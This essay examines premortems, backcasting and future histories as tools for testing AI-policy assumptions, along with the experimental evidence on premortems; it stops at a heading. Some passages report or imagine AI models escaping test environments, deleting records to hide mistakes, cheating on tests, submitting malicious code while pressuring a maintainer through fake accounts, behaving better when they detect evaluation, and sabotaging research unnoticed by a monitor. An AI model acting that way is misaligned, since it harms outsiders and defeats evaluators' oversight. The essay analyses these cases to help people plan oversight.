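# Imagined Histories in AI Strategy: Premortems, Backcasts and Future Histories as Tests of Assumptions

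## What is an imagined history, and how do the three main kinds differ?

An imagined history describes a future as if it had already happened. Because it is written in the past tense, an author who says that a policy failed in 2032 has to explain what went wrong, when, and who did what. Military strategists, energy analysts and project managers each developed a version of the practice, and people who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have since adopted it. Its three main forms are the premortem, the backcast and the future history.

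In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down why. Suppose a government is considering a law that would require AI companies to let independent evaluators test their most powerful models before release. One official might write that the law failed because companies kept their strongest models for internal use and so never "released" them. Another might write that the evaluators could not hire anyone able to run the tests.

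A backcast is a plan made by starting from a desired future and working backward to the steps that would lead to it. For example, suppose a law has succeeded and evaluators are catching dangerous models in 2032. They probably had full access to those models by 2030, which would have required trained staff by 2029 and a budget by 2028.

The third kind, the future history, is a dated narrative of coming events, written forward or as a look back from a later date. For example, the law passes in 2027, a company challenges it in court in 2028, and a foreign competitor releases an untested model during the trial. The author then has to decide how the legislature responds.

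### Ending, direction and purpose

Participants in a premortem or a backcast take the ending as given, so they don't have to defend its likelihood. In *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described the choice underlying these methods. An analyst can extrapolate from present tendencies, or can first set up a future to achieve or avoid and then ask what sequence of events might lead there. Kahn allowed goals as remote as world government or total arms control, and accepted implausible steps along the way because analysts could not otherwise think about such goals at all. He thought the two approaches would in principle reach the same results if analysts carried them through rigorously. But they seldom have the intention or the ability to do so, and in practice the results depend on whether they start from the present or the future.

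Most future histories of AI start from the present. For *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote a history of 2022, treated it as fact, wrote 2023 on that basis, and repeated the process. Each year therefore limits what can plausibly come next. In his history, fun but erratic chatbots draw customers in 2022, investors put a lot of money into new products in 2023, and the excitement fades by 2024 because the products have not met expectations. Kokotajlo worked in this order because most authors begin with an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events don't follow a planned ending.

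In such cases, the look back is only a literary form. According to an article on scenario-writing in MIT Sloan Management Review, the finished product is typically a narrative in which someone in the future recounts what led there. A team can reason forward from today and then put the result into the past tense. It can also choose the ending first and then tell the story in date order, so that it reads like a forecast. Tense and order are therefore a poor guide to how the author reasoned, and it is more useful to ask whether the ending could have changed during the writing.

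The three kinds also differ in purpose. A premortem produces a warning for people who can still change the plan. A backcast produces a recommendation, although the term is used loosely. Kok et al. (2011) include undesirable futures among the possible endpoints of backcasting, which brings it close to the premortem. Future histories can be forecasts, warnings or recommendations. Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario about superhuman AI, as a best guess at what would happen, while the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from the same team, is by its own description "a recommendation, not a prediction".

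| Method | Ending fixed in advance? | Direction of reasoning | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | Yes: the plan has failed | Backward, from failure to causes | Warning |
| Backcast | Yes: a desired future has arrived | Backward, from goal to steps | Recommendation |
| Future history | Often not | Usually forward, whatever the tense of the telling | Forecast, warning or recommendation |

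What counts against an imagined history depends on its purpose. Events that diverge from a forecast are evidence against it. A warning, however, may fail to come true because people acted on it. To reject a recommendation, a critic has to argue that its steps are impossible or that its goal is not worth reaching. Showing that governments are unlikely to take those steps answers only part of the case. Some readers confuse these purposes. In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Kokotajlo said that some people had read AI 2027 as a statement of what will happen, although most had not (Sun and Kokotajlo, 2025, *forecasts vs. fiction*).

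### Where the methods came from

The scenario, a description of one possible future, grew out of Cold War war games. In *The Future of Scenarios*, the historian of science Peter Galison traces it to the circle around RAND, a research organisation that began as an American military project for forecasting intercontinental war. Kahn developed and popularised the form, and in 1962 he was already using the phrase "future history" for the imagined escalation or spread of a war. Galison reports that Kahn invented cases because thermonuclear wars were "unexperienced events", so there were no real cases to use.

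In one of Kahn's sketches, a Soviet general assures Premier Khrushchev that a surprise attack on the United States offers a good chance of escaping unharmed. Khrushchev imagines telephoning the order to fire. The officer who answers pretends that the line is bad, and when Khrushchev threatens to have him boiled in oil, he replies that this time he heard the order: "Don't fire!" Telling the attack as a scene shows that it depends on whether an officer obeys a telephone call, as well as on calculations about missiles and damage.

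Kahn (1967) later gave a fuller account of the benefits in *The Use of Scenarios*. He argued that scenarios force analysts to deal with details they could skip in an abstract discussion, and give them a feeling for the branching points where a choice sends events one way or another. By the early 1970s, planners at Royal Dutch Shell had adapted the technique to the oil market.

Backcasting began in a dispute over energy. In *Energy Strategy* (1976), Amory Lovins, a physicist working for the environmental group Friends of the Earth, compared two paths for the United States over the next 50 years. The "hard" path extended official policy and led to between 450 and 800 nuclear reactors by 2000. In the "soft" path, renewable sources met virtually all energy needs by 2025. Lovins objected that officials looked ahead "one power station at a time". He worked backward from a goal to determine what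 the country had to do, and when, to reach it.

Working in that direction changed present decisions. Lovins wanted towns that planned to heat houses from a central plant to use neighbourhood-sized hot-water tanks, because solar collectors could later take over heating the tanks. A planner concerned only with next year's fuel would have no reason to care about their size. Lovins also argued that spending money and time on the hard path would make the soft one steadily less attainable, an effect that does not appear in a projection of current trends.

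The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the approach backcasting. His *Energy Backcasting* (1982) proposed it as a method of policy analysis in which analysts set goals and then determine how to meet them. In a later definition, quoted by the consultancy The Cynefin Co, Robinson called it "explicitly normative" and said it concerns how people can obtain desirable futures, regardless of which futures are likely. Working backward was also meant to test whether the desired future was physically feasible. Researchers have since extended the method from energy to housing, land use and transport (Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg, *Walking Together by Asking Questions*, 2026).

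The premortem comes from project management. The psychologist Gary Klein brought it to a wide business readership with *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), published in the *Harvard Business Review*. In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has already failed and explains why, whereas in an ordinary critique it considers what might go wrong. Klein based the method on prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as though it were certain and already past. McDermott (2023), a former employee of Klein's, remembers him springing the exercise on a project's opening meeting some twenty years earlier, before the article appeared.

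### Alignment and takeoff

Alignment and misalignment recur in imagined histories of AI. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals, though not necessarily out of malice. In the 2024 entry of Kokotajlo's history, a company trains a chatbot to keep users engaged and measures engagement by the average length of a conversation. The chatbot learns to stall, which the training rewarded but the company did not want, and the developers notice and correct the measure. In the darker stories, the system's unintended goals are harder to spot, or the system is capable enough to resist correction.

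Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, especially by speeding up AI research. If AI systems do the work of AI researchers, they can help build better systems, which do the work faster still. People disagree about whether this would take months or decades, which matters for a policy such as the testing law. A legislature that needs two years to amend a statute can adjust to a slow takeoff, but in a fast one, the models its evaluators were trained to examine may be obsolete before the first amendment passes.

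Takeoff is also hard to narrate. Kokotajlo quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write down world economic output for every year until the explosion in AI ability. Shlegeris admitted that he could not produce a consistent version himself except for "a ridiculously fast takeoff". This may be evidence that takeoff would be fast, or it may only show that fast takeoffs are easier to write. A slow takeoff gives politicians, firms and rival states many more chances to react, and the author has to make up every reaction.

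### Forecasts and sets of scenarios

A probability forecast states how likely a defined event is, such as a 40 percent chance that the testing law passes by the end of 2027. With enough forecasts, anyone can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. An imagined history makes dozens of claims at once, and every added detail is another chance to be wrong. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of AI 2027 happening exactly as written is "extremely small". He still offers such work as prediction, and expects broad similarities between the story and events. Kahn said that a scenario is not a predictive device at all. Their disagreement affects how to use the results, because someone who holds Kahn's view can learn from a story without believing it.

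Forecasters usually begin by asking how often similar events have happened, but Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, points out that many of the largest questions about AI have no similar events to count. It recommends using scenario planning alongside forecasting, partly because scenarios help to identify which questions are worth forecasting.

Scenario planning in that sense compares several futures and asks how a strategy fares in each. Convergence Analysis gives an example that combines three arrival dates for human-level AI with three levels of difficulty in aligning it, making a grid of nine futures. The combinations can matter more than the separate parts. Earlier arrival might be preferable if alignment turned out to be easy, even though later arrival looks safer when considered alone. CFG, a European think tank, instead places five scenarios along two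 axes, the speed of AI progress and how far a few developers dominate it. Such grids grow quickly as factors are added. One study that Convergence Analysis reviews had 14 factors and 15,116,544 possible combinations, which its researchers reduced to four using an expert survey and a computer.

A set of scenarios shows whether the testing law would survive in different worlds, but it may include very little about how any of those worlds comes about. A single imagined history is useful mainly for tracing how one such world could develop.

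### Two claims about the methods

Supporters claim that imagined histories reveal hidden assumptions. The most important are load-bearing assumptions, which would force a major change in the plan if they proved false. Kokotajlo gives an example from an unpublished scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI. He realised that once one company pulled ahead, its competitors would have an interest in raising safety concerns and calling for regulation. That should be useful to anyone planning the testing law on the assumption that the industry will oppose it as a bloc. But this is one author's account of his own experience, and an hour of ordinary discussion might have produced the same idea.

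Critics claim that the methods make a favoured story more convincing than it deserves. Sun raised this objection with Kokotajlo, describing an "illusion of certainty" in which each step sounds reasonable and the reader loses track of how unlikely the whole sequence has become. Kokotajlo replied that people should write more scenarios, so that readers see many branches. A contest his team held to encourage this drew about 15 entries, most of them poor. Kahn had listed persuasiveness among the scenario's strengths, but conceded that a scenario may do little or nothing for the possibilities it leaves out.

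Both claims could be true of the same exercise. Officials who spend a day writing the history of the testing law's success will know more about the budget, staff and court case it depends on, but they may also become overconfident that it will succeed.

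## How does looking back from an imagined future expose a plan's assumptions?

Someone who has to explain why a plan failed must name a cause, which reveals something the planners had expected to go differently. Klein's premortem collects such causes from a group. Assumption-Based Planning, a method from RAND, helps planners turn these causes into assumptions they can rank and watch.

### Klein's procedure

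In Klein's exercise, once the team members have heard the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally not mention for fear of seeming impolitic. The leader asks each person in turn for one reason, starting with the project manager, and repeats the round until the list is complete. Afterwards the manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

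In a session on a billion-dollar environmental project, one executive wrote that interest had waned when the chief executive retired. Another wrote that a government agency had revised its policies, which weakened the business case.

The procedure could work in three ways, and the first is by treating failure as certain. If a leader asks what might go wrong, people can answer "probably nothing", but if they are told that the plan has already failed, they have to give a cause. Klein cites an experiment in which this framing made people 30 percent better at identifying reasons, although Jason Collins notes in *The premortem* that the experimenters counted the reasons without judging their quality.

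Private writing may also reduce conformity. In an open discussion, the first confident speaker tends to set the subject, and people with other worries may drop them. In a premortem, people write down their worries before hearing anyone else's. Finally, the premise that the plan has failed makes dissent acceptable, because a person who names a flaw is doing what the leader asked.

Klein's two success stories seem to show the premortem working in different ways. In the first, a team was preparing software for military air-campaign planners. A member who had said nothing during a long opening meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The exercise probably helped by giving people permission to speak. In the second story, a senior executive explained that a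 research project had failed because the team had no time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, though nobody had mentioned time during a 90-minute meeting. A senior executive hardly needed permission to object, so it's more likely that being asked to explain the failure brought the problem to light.

Someone who writes a future history alone gets only the benefit of certainty, since the other two mechanisms need a group.

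### From a cause to an assumption

In Klein's procedure, the project manager decides which reasons matter, but may also be the person most attached to the plan. Assumption-Based Planning offers some rules for that decision. RAND researchers developed it for the US Army as the Cold War ended and forecasts based on existing trends became less useful. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that an organisation's plans or operations depend on.

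A team can work back from a cause of the imagined failure to an assumption by asking what the planners must have believed if they saw no need to prepare for that cause. One cause can reveal several possible assumptions. For example, if interest waned when the chief executive retired, the planners had assumed either that the chief executive would stay or that a successor would care as much.

Dewar and colleagues usually work in the other direction, listing the assumptions first and then looking for events that could break them. But they also see value in starting from events, particularly for finding unstated assumptions, which they consider the hardest to identify and probably the most useful. Of the 23 assumptions they found behind one Army concept for future warfare, eight were implicit. One was that the United States would at least match any enemy in long-range weapons.

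The researchers then ask whether each assumption is load-bearing and whether it is vulnerable. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, but this was not load-bearing, because its operations would have been the same if it had fought alone. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, gives the example of a romantic dinner. The guest's availability is always load-bearing, but it is much more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday.

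Planners choose a signpost for each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable. A signpost is an observable event that shows the assumption is starting to hold or fail. If the dinner is on a patio, a morning forecast of rain is a signpost. Planners can also take shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. For a diner with an unreliable car, having it repaired is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

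Dewar finds that people usually think of shaping actions, which protect an assumption, more easily than hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. To hedge, a planner has to picture that failure. Dewar and colleagues therefore advise planners to treat a plausible failure as certain and invent a world in which it has happened. A team can use one imagined history to find an assumption and another to prepare for its failure.

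### Two techniques for intelligence analysts

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual for intelligence analysts, describes "What If?" analysis, in which the analyst assumes that an event has occurred and works backward to how it came about. Nate Huber, writing for the US Army War College's War Room, applies it to the use of carfentanil, an extremely potent opioid, as a weapon of mass destruction. Analysts concentrate on the indicators that would precede such an attack more than on its consequences. The technique resembles a premortem, but the analyst need not be trying to fix a plan, and the main product is a list of signs to watch for.

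The key assumptions check requires no story. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the technique, analysts write down their current judgment and list everything that must be true for it to hold. They then challenge each item and keep only those essential to the judgment.

The summary's example is the 2002 search for a sniper around Washington, DC. The initial assumption was that the sniper was a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. The check splits this description into five claims that investigators could question separately. For instance, a credible witness had reported the van, but the city's suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. The breakdown was made after these facts were known, so the example illustrates the check but doesn't prove that it would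 have led to an earlier arrest.

The check is a strong alternative to looking back because it requires less invention and may reveal a plan's basic premises faster. A story probably works better for assumptions about timing, since its author has to put events in order.

### A memo from December 2029

Suppose that the government considering the testing law holds a premortem while the law is still a bill. An official combines the answers into an invented memo dated December 2029:

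> The testing law failed. In March 2028 a model escaped from its test environment and damaged a hospital's network before the evaluators had finished their work. In June they approved another company's model, which had behaved well in every test. Within weeks it was deleting customers' records to hide its mistakes. In September a third company launched a model over the evaluators' objections. That winter the evaluators warned the public about a harmless model that had scored highly on a hacking test by finding the answers online. Companies then began to dispute every finding. In 2029 a foreign laboratory published a model that anyone could download, and criminals were using it the same day. It had the kind of hacking skills that had led an American company to restrict its own model in 2026.

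**Harm comes only after release.** The hospital incident contradicts this assumption, and events in 2026 had already weakened it. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) discovered that models in its hacking tests had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The incident caused no real-world harm, but a test that lets one model reach outsiders could also let an unreleased model reach them. In another AISI test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems.

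**Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.** The approved model that deleted records violates this assumption. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Anthropic's auditors use tools that read a model's internal activity, and they score from 1 to 10 how far the model treats a situation as a test and acts on that belief. A score of 6 or more means that the belief is linked to a concrete choice. LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Anthropic models. As cheema complains, Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

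That gap matters for a dispute over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the difference. The good behaviour should continue after release if it came from training, but the evaluators have learned much less if the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

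Mythos 5 also made the opposite mistake, treating real people as part of a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the AISI evaluation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is simulated, which means a bad result can count for more than a good one.

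**The plan assumes that a bad evaluation result would stop a release.** The third company could ignore the evaluators because the bill gives them access but no power to block a launch. American policy in 2026 gives the government even less power. In June, President Trump signed an order inviting companies to provide access for up to 30 days before release. The order includes no mandatory testing or government veto, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause against interpreting the order as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In May, a US government testing centre signed agreements to evaluate new models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. The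 agency later took down its announcement, according to the trade publication CIO Dive, though that does not show that the agreements had ended.

**The plan assumes that a test score reflects real ability.** The false alarm in the memo came from a model that cheated on a test. AISI has caught models cheating in its own tests and treats its count as a minimum, because its monitor may miss cases. This cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than to hide a danger.

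**Open-weight models stay well behind.** Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and no government can recall the copies. NPR reports that Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit software flaws. For the memo to come true, open-weight developers only have to match Mythos Preview by December 2029, even if they still trail the leading companies. Any lag shorter than three years and eight months would allow that. "Well behind" is therefore too vague to plan on, because the outcome depends on whether defenders repair the vulnerable software first.

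### Ranking the assumptions

Policy Horizons Canada (2018), the Canadian government's foresight unit, finds that workshop groups easily list many assumptions but struggle to pick the central ones. Dewar and colleagues suggest ranking them by risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance times its probability of failing in the period covered. Officials could ask forecasters for conditional forecasts of how much harm to expect if each assumption failed. The ranking below relies on judgment.

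| Assumption, highest risk first | Signpost | Action to take now |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use | An approved model does something in use that it never did in testing | Hedge: prepare to withdraw approved models within hours |
| A bad result stops a release | A company launches a model despite an unresolved objection | Shape: give evaluators the power to delay a launch |
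| Open-weight models stay far enough behind | A downloadable model matches Mythos Preview on hacking tests | Hedge: repair software in hospitals and utilities first |
| Harm comes only after release | A model acts on outside systems before its release | Shape: set containment rules for testing and internal use |
| A test score reflects real ability | A high score drops when evaluators repeat the test offline | Shape: have people review high-scoring runs |

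The assumption that test behaviour predicts later behaviour ranks first because passing a test means little without it, and the 2026 evidence against it is already substantial. The assumption about scores ranks last because, although it is vulnerable, evaluators can correct for cheating without changing the law, so the plan depends little on it. The middle of the ranking is more debatable. A government that expected companies to respect its evaluators' objections might put open-weight models second, since it cannot legislate for a foreign laboratory.

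Dewar and colleagues warn against cutting unlikely items from such a list too early. The disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once seemed an obvious one to cut.

They also want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake. A single approved model that misbehaves may be a fluke, so officials should decide in advance how many cases would count. Officials should also run the offline tests themselves, because a company has an interest in the result.

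A response has to start before its signpost appears if it would take longer than the warning the signpost gives. If amending the law takes two years, a government that waits for the first company to defy its evaluators will be too late. Adding the power to delay a launch is much easier while the law is still a bill. Repairing hospital software also has to start early, because the signpost for open-weight models appears only when criminals can download the model too.

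### Causes that nobody lists

A premortem can bring out only the worries that participants already have, including those they have kept quiet. Dewar accepts that planners cannot identify every way a plan could fail. Dewar and colleagues add that a team cannot know when its list of assumptions is complete.

Shared assumptions are especially hard to find. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) attributes many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar says success can make this worse, because the assumptions behind a plan that worked become habits and eventually nobody can challenge them. Changing the ending does not solve the problem if the same people write the story. This applies to scenario scrutiny, in which the author tries to write a plausible story of success.

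Even when someone imagines a cause, others may reject it. Dewar describes a group of American officers who met in 1940 to identify events that could lead to war. One suggested a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismissed the idea out of hand.

Outsiders can help expose a plan's assumptions. In late 2000, Dewar and colleagues told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that the company's plans appeared to assume an endless economic boom. The planner was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn. A downturn began before the company had finished considering it.

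For the Army, the RAND team took a different approach and asked 16 experts to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep and working out the Army's new role by asking ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The questions they chose showed which features of the world they thought the Army depended on, without requiring them to imagine a failure. But all of the experts worked at RAND, and almost half were serving officers, so they may have overlooked some of the same things.

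The officials who wrote the 2029 memo had a similar problem. They blamed the law's failure on AI models, companies, a foreign laboratory and gaps in the bill. They all worked for the government, and none suggested that ministers might press the evaluators to approve a model from a favoured domestic company.

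## Does assuming failure help people find a plan's weaknesses?

People who assume that a plan has failed usually think of more reasons for failure, and they lose some confidence in the plan. There is much less evidence that they then change the plan, or that the changed plan works better. The table grades the evidence on each point separately because a method can do well on one and badly on another.

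| What researchers measured | Effect of a premortem | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | Usually more | Moderate |
| Quality of reasons | Better than brainstorming in two experiments with professionals | Limited |
| Confidence in the plan | Falls | Fairly strong |
| Changes to the plan | Mixed | Weak |
| Final outcome | Fewer errors in one set of short exercises | Very weak |

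### How 30 percent more reasons became 30 percent more accuracy

The 30 percent figure in Klein's 2007 article comes from the only experiment the article cites, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. According to Collins, people in the experiment gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen.

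Klein described the result differently, writing that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". But the researchers only counted reasons and didn't compare them with the causes of a real event, so they could not know whether the reasons were correct.

Other writers have since repeated the figure in various forms. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a position paper by contractors at US Department of Energy sites, puts the gain at "up to 30%" and applies it to finding risks. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) leaves out "correctly" but keeps "ability", citing both the experiment and Klein. The biggest change is in *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a study of how a health centre could help patients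 stop smoking, which describes the 30 percent as a gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. That would make prospective hindsight a forecasting method, but participants in the 1989 experiment were explaining an event, and nobody tested whether they could predict one.

The 30 percent comparison also changes both timing and certainty, since an event that has happened is past and certain. A leader could separate the two by saying "this plan will fail next year", which makes the failure certain but keeps it in the future. Certainty seems the likelier cause of the longer lists, since it rules out the answer "probably nothing".

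Looking back may still affect which causes people name. In a 1992 study, people imagined themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* concluded that the time frame affected how stable the causes they named were. A lack of ability is a stable cause of failing an exam, for instance, while a bad night's sleep is a temporary one. If certainty produces the extra reasons, the past tense of an imagined history helps mainly by stopping people from disputing the ending.

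### Are the reasons any good?

The best evidence on quality comes from an experiment that Gallop, Willy and Bischoff published in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or brainstorming. Every team received the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

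A panel of senior academics then rated the results without knowing which method each team had used. A risk counted as high quality only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Collins reports that the premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also look for potentially catastrophic risks that the original planners missed. The premortem teams were better at finding those too. Of the premortem experiments described here, this one comes closest to checking whether people's reasons were correct.

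The experiment was still small, with 101 people in teams of four to six. That makes only 17 to 25 teams, so a few unusually good ones could have affected the result. People in a premortem also usually write alone before they speak, so assuming failure is not its only difference from brainstorming. In *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a thesis on the study, Gallop credits the method with making it safe for team members to criticise each other and question assumptions. That may be right, but the experiment compared two whole procedures, so it cannot show which part of the premortem helped.

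An experiment with auditors supports the same conclusion. *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018) describes how Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) asked 111 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm to identify fraud risks. The auditors identified more risks, and better ones, with premortems than with brainstorming. Auditors already look for trouble as part of their job, so the benefit probably didn't come only from having permission to be negative.

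The largest field record, EFCOG's review of 39 premortems at the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility, is harder to interpret. The premortems took about three hours each and produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per premortem. The projects' official registers later included 425 risks, of which 313 (74 percent) came from premortems. A later activity-by-activity review of each project found the rest. The two methods found serious and minor risks in similar proportions.

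EFCOG concluded that premortems find risks "far more efficiently than other techniques". But the premortem always came first, so it had the first chance at the obvious risks. The 74 percent is also a share of only the risks that somebody found, so risks that both methods missed would not lower it.

### Lower confidence is not always better

Premortems are reputed to cure overconfidence. In 2010, Veinott, Wiggins and Klein asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some students held a premortem. Others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or wrote a critique, and a control group did none of these. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. The researchers attributed this both to treating failure as certain and to focusing on the reasons for it.

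Confidence then recovered as the students proposed solutions, and it rose most in the premortem group. The increase may have been justified, because they had fixed some of the plan's faults. They may also have felt that a problem was solved just because they had written down a response to it.

In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) tested whether imagining success would have a similar effect. They asked 53 students to consider an email from their university about a possible security breach, which gave them five days to change their passwords. Some students explained why this plan had failed completely and others why it had succeeded, while a control group did an unrelated task. All the students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after these tasks. Confidence fell most in the premortem group, and the difference was large by the usual standards (d = 0.81).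 Only that group differed from the control group, so imagining success had no clear effect.

In another experiment, Keysor and colleagues compared students who did a premortem alone with students who did one in a group. They found no significant difference in confidence, but with only 43 students they could easily have missed one. They also wrote that the procedure had improved idea generation, but they reported results only for confidence and for how well the students thought they understood the plan.

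A drop in confidence is an improvement only if confidence was too high. Suppose a team gives its plan a 90 percent chance of success, and a premortem lowers this to 70 percent. The new estimate is more accurate if seven in ten such plans succeed, but less accurate if nine in ten do, and then the team may drop a good plan. Experiments in which students rate an imaginary plan cannot show whether the lower estimate is more accurate, because the plan is never carried out.

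This distinction matters for AI projects. A company that is too sure of its safety measures would benefit from doubt. But an official with a sound plan for testing AI models could lose a legislative vote if a premortem frightened the plan's supporters.

### Blaming someone else

The largest set of experiments used tasks with real results. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. In the first study, 937 people predicted results in the NBA playoffs. In the second, 708 people made fantasy football predictions, and in the third, 615 people set themselves a health goal. The 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. All except those with health goals could earn money based on their results.

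After making a prediction or setting a goal, some participants wrote at least two reasons for an imagined outcome. The outcome was bad in the premortem, good in what the researchers called a "preparade", and left open in a "preflection". Other participants did no exercise. Each study compared three of these four conditions. Participants then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or revising a prediction.

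Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with preparades. They also made people more likely to name causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less likely to name their own skill or effort. Psychologists call this self-serving attribution, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on circumstances.

The outside causes may sometimes have been the right ones, since someone who predicts basketball games can't control a player's injury. But luck presumably matters about as much to a good set of predictions as to a bad one, so at least one group was probably misjudging it. Gandhi and colleagues show that the imagined ending changes where people look for causes, but not whether the people imagining failure or those imagining success were closer to the truth.

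This matters when an AI developer is asked why its own project failed. Suppose a company plans to use one AI model to monitor a more capable one, and its staff imagine that the capable model has sabotaged the company's research without being caught. They might blame plausible outside causes, such as a rival forcing an early launch, the government setting its safety standards too late, or the chips for proper testing never arriving. But they might leave out the company's own mistakes, such as managers overruling the safety team or nobody checking whether the monitor could recognise sabotage.

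The two lists lead to different decisions. A company that blames its imagined failure on a rival may decide to move faster so that the rival can't pressure it. If the real weakness is an untested monitor, moving faster makes failure more likely. A premortem could therefore make the plan more dangerous even as it lowers the staff's confidence. The list of outside causes would also give managers a ready excuse if the project did fail.

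It is uncertain how far the finding applies to companies. The participants in these experiments were online volunteers explaining their own results, whereas a company has employees who can point out each other's mistakes. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams, 68 people in all, at the start of a year-long project to make a game. The reasons they gave for failure were mainly poor execution of the design, poor communication and an overly complex game, all of which were largely under their control. Since all ten teams held a premortem, we can't tell what they would have said without one, but their answers show that professionals don't always make excuses.

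### From reasons to a better plan

The game teams identified an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them, but few reduced the complexity of their games. Adding a weekly meeting to improve communication is easier than removing levels, which means losing part of the game the team wanted to make. An AI company might similarly add another safety test to its plan when the premortem had given it a reason to delay the launch.

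Other results on changes to plans conflict. In the torpedo experiment, the panel judged that premortem teams recommended more effective changes, but nobody had to pay for them or carry them out. Dickinson reports that a study of premortems among 187 undergraduates in six classes (Luth, Flinchbaugh and Crawford, 2017) found that teams took action to improve their results. Gandhi and colleagues, with many more participants, found no difference between conditions in whether people took action, but their participants worked alone, with no colleagues to hold them to a promised change.

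There is even less evidence about final outcomes. For *Premortem light* (2016), researchers gave 48 trainee officers at Michigan Tech six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team used a shortened premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on a single approach less often and made significantly fewer errors, without taking longer overall. Because each team tried both methods, differences in ability between teams cannot explain the result. But these were short physical tasks, and a team could see almost at once whether its plan had worked.

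Assuming failure may not be necessary for such gains. In *Tackling upcoming projects*, Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues (2023) tested an "event preview" with 119 teams of three. Before a timed puzzle task, some teams discussed what they expected, what result they wanted, what might help or hinder them, and what they would do. These teams appeared to solve more puzzles and communicate better than teams that held no preview. The study did not include a premortem for comparison, so any structured conversation before the task might have helped as much.

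None of these experiments compares the outcomes of large projects with and without a premortem. To make that comparison, researchers would need many similar projects and permission to choose at random which ones held a premortem. That might be possible for office software, but there are few attempts to build superhuman AI, and no two are alike.

### Can an AI model do the premortem?

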